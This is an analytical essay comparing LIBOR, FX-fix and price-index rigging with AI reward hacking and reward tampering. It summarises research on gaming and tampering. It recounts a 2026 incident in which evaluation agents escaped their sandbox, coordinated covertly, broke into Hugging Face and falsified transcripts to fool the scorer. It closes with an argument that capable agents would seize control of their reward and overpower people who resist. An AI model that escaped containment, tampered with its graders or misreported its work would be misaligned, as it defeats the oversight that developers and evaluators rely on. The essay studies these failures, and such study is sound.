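# Rigged Financial Benchmarks and AI Reward Tampering: Evidence from LIBOR, the FX Fix and Price Reporting

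## How a reference settles a contract and how a score trains a model

A financial reference is a published number, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or the price of a fuel, that contracts use to set what one party pays another. One of the most widely used was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another without putting up collateral. From 2002 onwards, investigators in the United States, Britain and elsewhere found that traders at energy companies and banks had falsified the reports behind several references, or had traded to move the references. The traders held contracts that would pay more if the number were a little higher or lower.

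Developers of artificial intelligence also depend on such numbers. A program, a person or another model scores what an AI system produces, and training changes the system so that it produces more of what scored well. Systems sometimes score well in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the system interferes with the process that produces the score, for instance by editing the test or the file that holds the result. The financial cases are useful here because they are well documented. Investigators could compare traders' messages with their positions and the published numbers, and regulators then tried several remedies.

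Finance and AI use the word "benchmark" for different things. Here, "reference" means the financial number and "evaluation" means a test that scores an AI model. The "record" is the stored number, report or score used to compute a payment or a training reward, and the "underlying" is what the record is meant to measure.

### The swap and its reset

Two parties who contract on a future price need a way to agree on what that price is at settlement. Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, give the example of a forward contract for gold, under which the buyer pays the difference between a price agreed in advance and the market price at settlement. The two sides have opposite interests in how the market price is measured. They could argue about it, or avoid the argument by delivering actual gold, but using a number published by somebody else is cheaper.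 A published number also helps people who know little about the market, since a borrower who can look up LIBOR can judge whether a bank's quote is competitive. The arrangement is less reliable when one of the parties helps produce the number, because Duffie and Stein regard the incentive to manipulate it as especially severe then.

The interest-rate swap was the most important contract for LIBOR. One party agrees to pay a fixed rate of interest on a notional amount, the other agrees to pay a floating rate on the same amount, and they exchange the difference on set dates. In a simple swap, they never exchange the notional amount. The periodic payments on the floating side are called resets, and most contracts in dollars, sterling and euros tied them to LIBOR or its euro counterpart, EURIBOR.

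Suppose the notional amount is $1 billion, the fixed rate is 4.00 percent and both sides pay every three months. If three-month LIBOR for the period is 4.40 percent, the party paying fixed receives

$1 billion × (4.40% − 4.00%) × ¼ = $1 million.

If LIBOR had been one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) higher, that party would have received another $25,000 from the other side. An agent's stake is the amount it gains when the record moves by one unit. The formula includes the published rate but not the rate any bank actually paid to borrow that day.

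The *Final Notice* (2012) against Barclays from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, records that the bank's derivatives traders knew on any given day how a one-basis-point move in LIBOR or EURIBOR would affect their books. Most interest-rate futures, which are exchange-traded bets on the same rates, settled on the third Wednesday of March, June, September and December, using the rates published two days earlier. Traders with large futures positions therefore cared a great deal about the rates published on those four Mondays.

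The FSA cited an estimate that privately negotiated interest-rate derivatives had a notional value of $554 trillion in the first half of 2011, of which about $171 trillion referred to dollar rates. Notional values overstate the money at risk, since only differences in interest change hands, but they show how many contracts depended on a few daily numbers. Loans were also tied to LIBOR. Duffie and Stein report that it was used in 97 percent of the $3.4 trillion syndicated loan market, in which groups of banks lend jointly to large borrowers.

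### How banks produced LIBOR

A group of London banks led by Manufacturers Hanover introduced LIBOR in 1969 to attract international borrowers, and by 1984 it was an official rate of the British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body. Under the definition the association used from 1998, each bank on a panel gave the rate at which it "could borrow funds" just before 11 a.m. London time if it asked for and accepted offers from other banks in a reasonable market size.

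The word "could" in that definition meant that a bank did not need to have borrowed anything. It had to estimate the rate it would have paid, and on many days it had no loan of the right length to go by, because banks seldom borrowed from each other for three or six months at a time. For EURIBOR, banks estimated a slightly different hypothetical rate, the one at which one "prime bank" was offering euro deposits to another. The FSA read both definitions as limiting the bank to considerations of borrowing and lending between banks, which ruled out what its derivatives traders stood to gain.

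Barclays left the judgement to submitters, employees on the desk that managed the bank's short-term funding. They entered figures in a spreadsheet for ten currencies and fifteen maturities, from overnight to one year. The data company Thomson Reuters collected the submissions from every panel bank, checked them for gross errors and calculated the rates on the association's behalf.

Until February 2011, the dollar LIBOR panel had 16 banks. For each maturity, Thomson Reuters removed the four highest and four lowest submissions and took the mean of the remaining eight. If the banks had submitted 5.30, 5.31, 5.32 and so on up to 5.45 percent, the mean of the remaining figures, 5.34 to 5.41, would have been 5.375 percent. If the highest bank had typed 6.45 by mistake, the result would have been the same. Trimming protects well against a single absurd figure, but much less well against a small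 shift by a bank near the middle or against several banks shifting together. EURIBOR used a larger panel of at least 40 banks and dropped the highest and lowest 15 percent of submissions.

Anyone with a data subscription could see each bank's daily submission alongside the final rate, which made odd figures visible. During the financial crisis, publishing the submissions also gave banks a reason unrelated to swaps to submit low figures, because journalists and investors read a high submission as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

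### Currency fixes and commodity indices

A fix is a reference rate computed at a set time of day, and the word is also used for the time itself. Currency trading runs continuously from Monday morning in Sydney to Friday evening in New York, so it has no natural closing price, but funds that hold foreign shares and bonds need one to value them. The WM Company had supplied one since 1994 through the WM/Reuters rates, of which the 4pm London fix became by far the most used. *Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, describes how the fix was then calculated for the main currencies. WM took 61 snapshots of a single electronic trading platform, one every second in a window from 30 seconds before 4pm to 30 seconds after. Each snapshot held a recent trade and the best standing offers to buy and to sell.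 Software discarded seconds with no new trade and trades priced outside the best offers. Each remaining trade gave either a buying or a selling price, and the software estimated the other from the gap between the offers. The fix was the average of the median buying price and the median selling price. The snapshots recorded prices but not volumes, so a small trade could count as much as a large one. Dealers commonly promised clients the fix rate before it was known, then traded around the window to cover themselves, and profited if the rate moved the right way. The FSB advised a wider window, and Finance Magnates, a trade publication, later reported that WM had decided to adopt one.

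Commodity price indices rely on reports from traders. A cargo of oil or a day's gas at a pipeline junction is often sold privately, so specialist publishers, known as price reporting agencies, ask traders what they paid. *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes two such publications. Reporters for *Gas Daily* gathered prices and volumes for more than 100 locations, mostly by telephone or fax, and its publisher, Platts, said that it looked for outliers and cross-checked deals with the other party. *Inside FERC*, also a Platts newsletter, had traders email a standard spreadsheet of their fixed-price deals for the coming month. Contracts then used these published prices. For example, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power bought its short-notice gas from the energy company Reliant at the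 midpoint of that day's *Gas Daily* range. Oil prices are reported in much the same way. According to *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2012), from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, firms report voluntarily and need not report all their deals, and the agency's assessors often use judgement where trades are few.

### Attempt, score, update

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the reset is an adjustment to the AI system itself. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a prompt into probabilities for what to write next. Developers first fit those parameters to large amounts of text so that the model can produce plausible answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then repeatedly attempts tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts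 more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In one simple form of the method, the change in the parameters θ after an attempt *y* at a task *x* is proportional to

(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that attempt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more probable. The score is *r*, and *b* is a baseline, often the average score of several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model writes eight versions of a program. Three pass the tests and score 1, and five fail and score 0, so the average is 0.375. Then *r* − *b* is +0.625 for each passing version, which makes it more probable, and −0.375 for each failing one, which makes it less probable. Over many tasks and rounds, the patterns that led to passing versions become more common.

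Like the swap's formula, this one includes the record but not the underlying. If one of the three programs passed by doing the job and another by overwriting the test, both would have *r* = 1, and the algorithm would reinforce both by the same rule. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) points out that most scores used in training are proxies for something else people care about. For example, user ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and passing tests is a proxy for working code.

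What the proxy misses depends a good deal on the grader. Automated tests are the cheapest kind. A developer writes small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones, or checks a mathematical answer against a key. These tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only the cases the developer thought to include.

Human raters can assess qualities that no test measures, such as whether an explanation is clear. Some are users who click a thumbs-up, and others are paid to pick the better of two answers. But people are slower and more expensive than a program, and a training run needs a great many scores, so developers often train a second model on people's ratings and use it to score answers. This second model, called a reward model, is one kind of model judge. Another kind is a general-purpose language model given written scoring instructions.

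Model judges can give higher scores to answers with features nobody asked for. Rogero recounts an example that OpenAI disclosed in April 2026. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona in ChatGPT, and it scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers that did not. The trained models mentioned these creatures more often, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and several versions kept bringing up goblins. Nobody had tampered with the reward model, but repeated training amplified a small error in its scores.

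Public leaderboards usually influence a model through its developer's decisions rather than by entering the training formula. Some rank models by their results on a fixed set of evaluations. Others show visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, ask which is better, and calculate ratings from the votes, much as chess federations rate players from wins and losses. Because customers and investors read these rankings, a developer may consider them when choosing which version to release or what to train on next.

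### Matching the roles

The table compares the three financial references with a training run and a public leaderboard. "Loose" marks a cell where the comparison holds only in part.

| Role | LIBOR | 4pm currency fix | Gas price index | Training run | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Submitter at a panel bank | Anyone trading in the window (loose) | Trader who reports deals | The model, through its output (loose) | Developer that enters a model |
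| Administrator | British Bankers' Association | WM Company | Publisher, such as Platts | Developer that runs the grader (loose) | Operator of the leaderboard |
| Settled party | Both sides of a swap | Fund and its dealer | Buyer and seller of gas | The model, whose parameters change (loose) | Developer, through sales and reputation (loose) |
| Underlying | Banks' cost of borrowing | Market exchange rate at 4pm | Price of gas at one location | Success at the intended task | Usefulness of the models |
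| Record | Submissions and published rate | Published mid-rate | Reports and published price | Stored score | Published rank |

LIBOR submitters reported a number directly, but dealers trading at the four o'clock FX fix did not, and neither does a model in training, which gives an answer for the grader to score. The comparison between a benchmark administrator and an AI developer is also inexact. The British Bankers' Association, which administered LIBOR, was not a party to the swaps that used the rate, whereas an AI developer runs the grader and is the first to suffer if the scores are false, because its model is worse than it believes. When a distorted rate settled a swap, every dollar one side gained came from the other. A training run has no such counterparty, and no contract sets what a higher rank on a leaderboard is worth.

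### The scandals and the main fines

Most of the sums below come from settlements, not contested trials. The list includes only the larger and better-documented cases and one small early case.

- December 2002: Dynegy, an energy company, and West Coast Power agreed to pay $5 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, over false reports to gas-price publishers. By the following March, FERC staff counted five companies that had admitted false reporting by their employees: Dynegy, AEP, Williams, CMS and El Paso.
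- 2005: American Electric Power (AEP) and its subsidiaries agreed to pay $81 million to three federal bodies, of which $60 million concerned false gas reports. The CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Settles Lawsuit with American Electric Power Company* (2005) put the agency's penalties in gas-market cases up to then at nearly $300 million.
- Spring 2008: newspapers reported suspicions that banks were misstating their LIBOR submissions.
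- 27 June 2012: Barclays settled over LIBOR and EURIBOR, for £59.5 million with the FSA and $200 million with the CFTC.
- November 2014: the FCA, the Financial Conduct Authority, which had taken over from the FSA, fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS a total of £1.115 billion over currency trading. The CFTC imposed more than $1.4 billion on the same five banks, another US regulator took $700 million from two of them, and the Swiss regulator took 134 million francs from UBS.
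- May 2015: Barclays, which had not been part of the November settlement, paid the FCA £284.4 million over its currency business, at that time the authority's largest fine, and paid the CFTC $400 million.
- 2016: the CFTC (2016) put its own running total at over $5.08 billion from 17 actions against banks and brokers. More than $3.21 billion of it concerned interest-rate references and more than $1.8 billion currency fixes.
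- 2017: Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, called for markets to leave LIBOR before 2022, a call that Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* discussed soon afterwards. The last panel of banks, for the dollar, stopped submitting in June 2023.
- May 2022: the commodities trader Glencore settled with the CFTC over fuel-oil price assessments. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC's 2022 Enforcement Results Confirm Continued Commitment to Robust Program* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the sum as $1.186 billion.
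- July 2025: the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, because the trial judges had misdirected the juries.
- October 2026: the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees on 7 October, as reported in Associated Press' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). One of the five had received an eight-year sentence, according to the CCRC (2026), the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which had referred their cases to the court. Two days later the court also overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, who had received five years over EURIBOR, as Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, reported. These rulings concerned the criminal cases against individuals. The banks' settlements with regulators were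 separate proceedings.

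## Falsifying a record, moving what it measures and exploiting a poor measure

People use "manipulation" for three ways of getting a better number from a financial benchmark or a grader: misreporting the facts, changing the facts, and finding a case that the measure gets wrong. A remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

Two questions are enough to classify most cases. The first is whether an honest person applying the published procedure to the true facts would have got the same number. If not, somebody falsified the record. If so, the second question is whether the quantity being measured changed along with the record. If it did, the agent moved what the record measures; otherwise, the agent exploited a poor measure.

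A trader whose swaps pay more when three-month LIBOR is high might work at a bank that could honestly submit 4.40 percent. If the trader persuades the bank's submitter to enter 4.43, the record is falsified, because nobody's borrowing cost has changed. The bank could instead move what LIBOR measures by borrowing so heavily that lenders start charging 4.43, and submitters who then entered 4.43 would be telling the truth. A bank that wanted to seem healthy could exploit a poor measure by raising its most expensive money through a type of loan that LIBOR's definition leaves out. Its submission would be accurate but would make its borrowing look cheaper than it was.

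An auditor has a fair chance of catching the false 4.43 by comparing it with the bank's actual loans, but would pass the true 4.43 because the loans behind it exist. A reference that takes more money to move would help in that case, as would a regulator who looks at the trader's swaps and asks why the bank overpaid. Neither the auditor nor the regulator can do much about the uncounted loans, because only the administrator can fix that problem by rewriting the definition.

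### The yen campaigns at UBS

In December 2012 the FSA fined the Swiss bank UBS £160 million for its conduct on LIBOR and EURIBOR between 2005 and 2010. UBS settled early, so no court tested the findings in that case, but the FSA could quote the traders' own chats, emails and phone calls. It counted at least 1,900 documented requests to influence yen LIBOR over the six years. More than 800 went to UBS's own submitters, more than 80 to traders at other panel banks and more than 1,000 to brokers, the middlemen who arrange loans and trades between banks. (A request that covered two maturities, or two days, counted as two.)

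The FSA described three campaigns in detail, all run by a man it called Trader A. Early in 2007 he held large positions tied to the three-month yen rate. He wanted the rate high until early February and low from the end of March to mid-May.

Trader A began with his own bank, UBS, where traders on a short-term rates desk in Zurich chose the yen submissions until September 2009. Between 17 January and 5 February 2007, he asked them for a high three-month figure at least 18 times, and they agreed every time. UBS's submissions were in the top quarter of the panel on all but one day. In the spring, when he needed the rate low, he made at least 27 more requests. The submitters agreed to all but one, which went unanswered, and 34 of the bank's 36 submissions in that period were below the published rate.

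That pattern fits the requests, but a bank with unusually cheap funding would also submit below the published rate most days. A chat on 29 March is better evidence. The manager who supervised the submitters told Trader A that an unbiased figure would probably be 0.69 percent. He refused to go seven basis points away from the truth because that might get UBS banned. UBS then submitted a figure two basis points below 0.69. Records of both the honest estimate and the submission rarely survive, and here they show that UBS falsified its figure by two basis points.

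UBS was only one bank on the panel, and trimming and averaging limited how far its submission alone could move the rate. Trader A therefore asked traders at other banks for help and offered to have UBS's submissions adjusted to suit them in return. Sometimes he first made a trade with one of them so that both would profit from the rate he wanted.

Brokers gave Trader A access to many more submitters. On 18 July 2007 a broker asked a submitter at another bank for a particular figure. The submitter said it made no difference to him, agreed, and asked the broker to make sure Trader A knew about the favour. To pay brokers for this work, UBS traders arranged nine "wash trades" through one firm. These deals cancelled each other out and existed only to produce commission, which came to more than £170,000. Another firm received £15,000 a quarter for at least 18 months for what the parties called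 a "fixing service".

By June 2009 Trader A had positions maturing on the 29th that were tied to the six-month rate, and he valued them at $2 million per basis point. In the week before, he made at least 21 requests to four brokers. On the 29th he went through the panel bank by bank with one of them, giving the figure he wanted from each. UBS raised its own six-month submission from 0.72 to 0.75 percent.

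For his next campaign, which he called "operation 6m", he needed a high six-month rate through July and a steep fall after 10 August. A broker warned him that a sudden drop would look suspicious, especially if two other banks dropped at the same time, so UBS lowered its submission by one or two basis points every few business days. The submission fell from 0.72 percent on 22 July to 0.60 percent on 28 August.

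The effect of this conduct on the published rate is less certain. In February 2007 Trader A told a trader at another bank that he was keeping three-month LIBOR one basis point too high, but he had reasons to boast. The FSA concluded only that the conduct created a risk that the published rates would be manipulated.

### False inputs for honest submitters

Brokers could also influence submissions without asking submitters for anything. Several sent out a daily forecast of LIBOR for each maturity, known as a run-through, which submitters found useful and some occasionally copied. By 6.45 a.m. on 28 June 2007, one broker had settled on 0.86 percent for the six-month rate. At 8.34 a colleague emailed him the higher rate that would suit Trader A, and later that morning he confirmed that he had changed his figure to match.

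Brokers also ran electronic screens where certain panel banks could look up cash rates, and they posted false rates there at Trader A's request. They also made bids and offers for cash loans that they did not intend to honor, a practice called spoofing. Trader A discussed false offers with one broker at least 12 times between July 2008 and June 2009. Once, the broker described offering cheap three-month money all morning and added that it was not true.

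A submitter who trusted the screen or the run-through could follow LIBOR's definition in good faith and still enter a wrong figure. By the test above, the record is false, because the same procedure applied to the true facts would have given a different number. The error was already in the submitter's source, so training the submitter, or giving the job to someone who held no swaps, would not have removed it. The bank would have had to check its sources against actual loans.

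| What Trader A sought | What it altered | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Favours from UBS submitters | UBS's submission | Falsified record |
| Favours from traders at other banks | Those banks' submissions | Falsified record |
| Direct requests by brokers | Other banks' submissions | Falsified record |
| Doctored run-throughs | A forecast that submitters consulted | Falsified input |
| False screen prices | The cash rates on display | Falsified input |
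| Fake bids and offers | The apparent price of a loan | Falsified input |
| Lower cash lending rates | The actual price of loans | Moved underlying, if it worked |

The fake offers are borderline between falsifying a record and moving what it measures. If a bank had accepted one and received the money at that price, the loan would have been real and the market rate would have changed. They count as falsified inputs because the brokers did not intend to honour them. The last row comes from the spring of 2007, when Trader A told a broker that he needed interbank lending rates kept down so that other banks' submissions would follow. Real loans at lower rates would have moved the market rate itself, and submitters would have been right to report the change. Dealers who traded to push the four o'clock currency fix did much the same with exchange rates.

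None of these methods exploited a poor measure in the strict sense. LIBOR's loose definition made a slightly wrong figure hard to disprove, but submitting a figure that one believes to be wrong is still falsification.

### Gaming and tampering in AI

AI researchers had drawn a similar distinction by 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, which turns the state of the world, or a model's answer, into a score. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

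Their example of gaming comes from Atari games. Researchers trained a reward model to score how well an agent was playing, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the reward model's scores rose while the agent's real game score collapsed. The agent had found a way of playing that scored well with the reward model but not in the game, and it had not altered the reward model. Their example of tampering is Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves cause the game to run arbitrary code. An agent could in theory use this to give itself a higher score. More generally, an agent might interfere with the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model scores, the model's code, or the place in memory where the result is stored.

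Leike and colleagues expected reward gaming and reward tampering to need different solutions. A more accurate reward model should reduce gaming, but it would not stop an agent that can bypass the reward model. To prevent that, developers might have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback. At the time, they thought the known examples of tampering were somewhat contrived and were unsure whether tampering would be a problem in practice.

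*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives more exact definitions of two kinds of tampering, neither of which covers gaming. A designer relies on certain conditions, typically that the agent won't interfere with the reward function's source code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function alone but improperly influences the information the function receives.

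Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At each step it receives

R = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

The grid holds one diamond and three rocks, so an agent can honestly earn at most 1 per step, by delivering the diamond and keeping the rocks out of the goal area. An agent that could reach the program could tamper with the reward function by swapping its two terms, then earn 3 per step by pushing in the three rocks and leaving the diamond outside. If a camera counts the diamonds and the agent holds up a picture of a full goal area, the agent leaves the formula intact but gives it false input, much like a broker who doctors a screen. If the designer wanted clean diamonds but didn't specify this, an agent that delivers a muddy one has exploited a poor measure.

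Delivering the actual diamond moves the underlying, which is the AI's task. Finance differs because the two parties to a swap want a reference that neither of them controls. A trader who shifts the market to shift the reference has therefore done something wrong, even though the reference is accurate. A developer trains a model to change the facts, so the AI taxonomies have no separate class for moving the underlying.

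This class appears again when the underlying is a person's opinion. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical automated assistant that learns from how satisfied its user is. It might encourage the user to depend on addictive games, because the resulting preferences are easier to satisfy. The user would then sincerely give high ratings. If the underlying is the user's satisfaction at the time of rating, the assistant has moved it and the record is accurate. *REALab* instead takes the underlying to be what the user would have wanted before any such influence, which makes the ratings corrupt. The two questions cannot settle which definition to use, so somebody has to decide what the ratings are meant to measure, ideally before training starts.

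### Measuring tampering against a baseline

REALab is a simulated world in which researchers can measure tampering. It stores the reward in simulated physical objects, for example as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away. In most simulations, the agent cannot alter the channel that delivers its reward. The researchers measure corruption as the difference between the value the feedback program wrote and the value the agent later read.

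In one task, small apples are worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An agent that learned from immediate reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations gathered apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat worse than the demonstrator. A third agent, which learned from advice on how good each possible action was, gathered apples as intended until it happened to come close to a block, and then picked the block up.

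Kumar and colleagues do not define tampering by the corruption figure. An agent that is only exploring may knock a block over, and they say they have no principled way to tell deliberate interference from a failure to keep the mechanism working. They suggest comparing both the agent's corruption figure and its success at the real task with a baseline agent's.

LIBOR investigators had no such baseline. They could use the published rate to compare UBS with other banks, but some of those banks may have been submitting false figures too. Only the submitters knew what UBS would have submitted without Trader A, except on the few occasions when somebody typed it into a chat. Checking a record against what it measures can also be expensive. *REALab* describes another hypothetical case, in which an AI that runs a trading firm subtly alters the program that computes its profit. The owners could expose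 the change by regularly selling everything and counting the cash, but this would cost them a lot of money if the assets were hard to sell.

### Getting hold of the answers

A student's theft of an exam answer key is hard to classify. The examiner records the mark that the answers deserve, so nobody has falsified the record, and the student's knowledge has not changed. By the two questions, the theft exploits a poor measure. But writing a better exam would not help if the student could steal the next key too, because the mark is evidence of knowledge only while the key is secret. The theft therefore has the effect of gaming, but the remedy is the one for tampering, which is to secure the key.

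An incident in July 2026 involved both. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026), in its first account on 21 July, described the models as going after the test solutions, which would make the incident a theft of the answer key.

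A later investigation complicates that. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right flag but believed, from reading about the evaluation, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

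The agents therefore looked for ways to make a pass appear legitimate. METR sorted their plans by target: the software they were supposed to break into, the transcripts of their own work, and the grading process. Altering a transcript or interfering with the grading is falsification. Replacing the software with an easier version is closer to holding the picture up to the camera. The agent would really have broken into a program, and the scorer would have correctly recorded a success, but it would have been the wrong program. The agents went beyond planning in some cases, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

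The evidence on motive is not quite settled. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's findings, still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR had the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, the most direct evidence of an AI system's aims currently available, but there was so much of it that the team relied on AI tools to read it, which they considered often unreliable. Both aims were probably present.

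OpenAI called the behaviour reward hacking, which is correct, but the term covers both stealing a key and forging a transcript. It also disclosed that its own version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the agents' further efforts did not raise their score. Unlike Trader A, who knew how LIBOR was calculated, the agents seem not to have known how they were scored.

The evaluation itself had a fault that made this more likely. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. An agent can't raise its score on such a task except by cheating. Tighter security would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but removing the impossible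 tasks, or giving credit for reporting that a task is impossible, would have taken away much of their reason to go there.

### The sources that settle prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and each contract names a source used to determine who has won. This makes the source a reference, sometimes without its publisher having asked for that. Three incidents involving Polymarket, one of the best-known prediction markets, show how well the classes apply outside banking.

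One Polymarket contract paid out if Russia captured the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. Polymarket settled such bets using a map of the front line by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance in the city on 15 November, just as the bet was being decided. The winners were paid, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Kyiv Post's *A War Turned Into a Global Casino* reported that the institute confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit". According to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025), the institute dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, slightly later than 404 Media did.

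This is a falsified record, because the front line had not moved and an honest mapmaker would not have drawn the advance. The motive is less certain. Responsible Statecraft noted that the Institute for the Study of War's statement of 17 November did not mention betting, and the link to the bet is inferred from the timing. The institute has since changed its procedure. According to its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, a note on the map now warns readers while editing is under way, and the map counts as the day's assessment only once a second note declares it final. That should protect anyone who waits for the second note, unless an insider is able to mark a false map as final.

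The weather case is harder to classify. Polymarket also took bets on the daily temperature in Paris, which it settled using readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Twice in April 2026 the reading jumped unexpectedly, and users who had bet on a jump won, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting on each occasion was more than double the usual volume for such contracts that month. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentioned a hair dryer, a lighter and a lucky coincidence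 as possible explanations. The investigation was still open at that point, so tampering was suspected but not established.

If the bettor used a hair dryer, the sensor was working correctly and the air next to it really was that warm. But a weather station reports on a city, and its readings represent the city only if nobody heats the instrument. On this view, the bettor broke a condition that the measurement depended on and fed it a false input, as Trader A's brokers did with their screens. Someone who thinks the bet was about the air at the sensor would say instead that the bettor moved the underlying. Testing the sensor's accuracy would not reveal the heating. Comparing its readings with those of nearby stations might, and a fence could help prevent it.

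*France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's national gambling regulator took a much broader step in July 2026, ordering internet providers to block Polymarket. A block reduces the number of people who bet on a sensor's readings, but it doesn't make the sensor more secure.

The target of the third incident was a journalist, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*. On 10 March 2026 he wrote a short post about an Iranian missile that had landed in open ground outside Jerusalem and hurt nobody. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and some needed the post changed to win. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, described death threats meant to make him rewrite it. One sender gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer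 (2026). CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* reported that he was also offered bribes, with $23 million at stake on the bet. He refused, and Polymarket blocked the accounts of those who had threatened him.

If Fabian had given in, the record would have been falsified through pressure on the person who wrote it. Trader A's brokers also tried to persuade submitters, promising a favour in return. The submitters they called knew that contracts depended on their figures, and their banks could have set rules for handling such calls, but Fabian learned that his post was being used to settle a bet only when the messages started to arrive.

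## Being paid by a record and being trained by one

Trader A at UBS knew what a one-basis-point move in yen LIBOR was worth to him, which way he wanted the rate to go, and on which day. An AI model in training holds no trading position and collects no money. A training algorithm scores the model's attempts and uses the scores to adjust its parameters, usually after the attempt is over. This can work even if the model has no information about its score or about being scored at all. If rigging depends on knowing the payoff and planning for it, the LIBOR case may be of little use for understanding AI.

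A record can shape behaviour through payment or through selection. Under payment, an agent expects to gain from a higher number and acts to get one. Selection happens outside the agent, in a process that keeps whatever scores well and discards the rest, so the agent may have no view about the score. Rogero mentions an early program that learned to steer a boat in a racing game but went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing. The program had not studied the scoring rules, but training made circling more common because it happened to score well.

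The same thing happens outside reinforcement learning. Rogero recounts another case, in which researchers trained models on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Payment and selection lead to different behaviour when the scoring changes. A trader who closes out his swaps immediately stops caring about LIBOR, but a habit selected by training can persist after it stops being rewarded, until further training weakens it.

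### Why a capable agent might seize its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its possible actions and picking those it expects to bring the most reward. But the agent has to learn from experience what the reward depends on.

Their example is a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world. But the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same, so the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. The reward could depend on either number.

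The argument needs six premises about such an agent:

1. It is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations for its experience, so it will consider the camera as well as the box.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts accordingly.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply, for example by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
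5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, some way of taking control of its reward probably exists, unless there is a theoretical reason why none could.
6. It will probably beat less capable agents, including people, who try to stop it.

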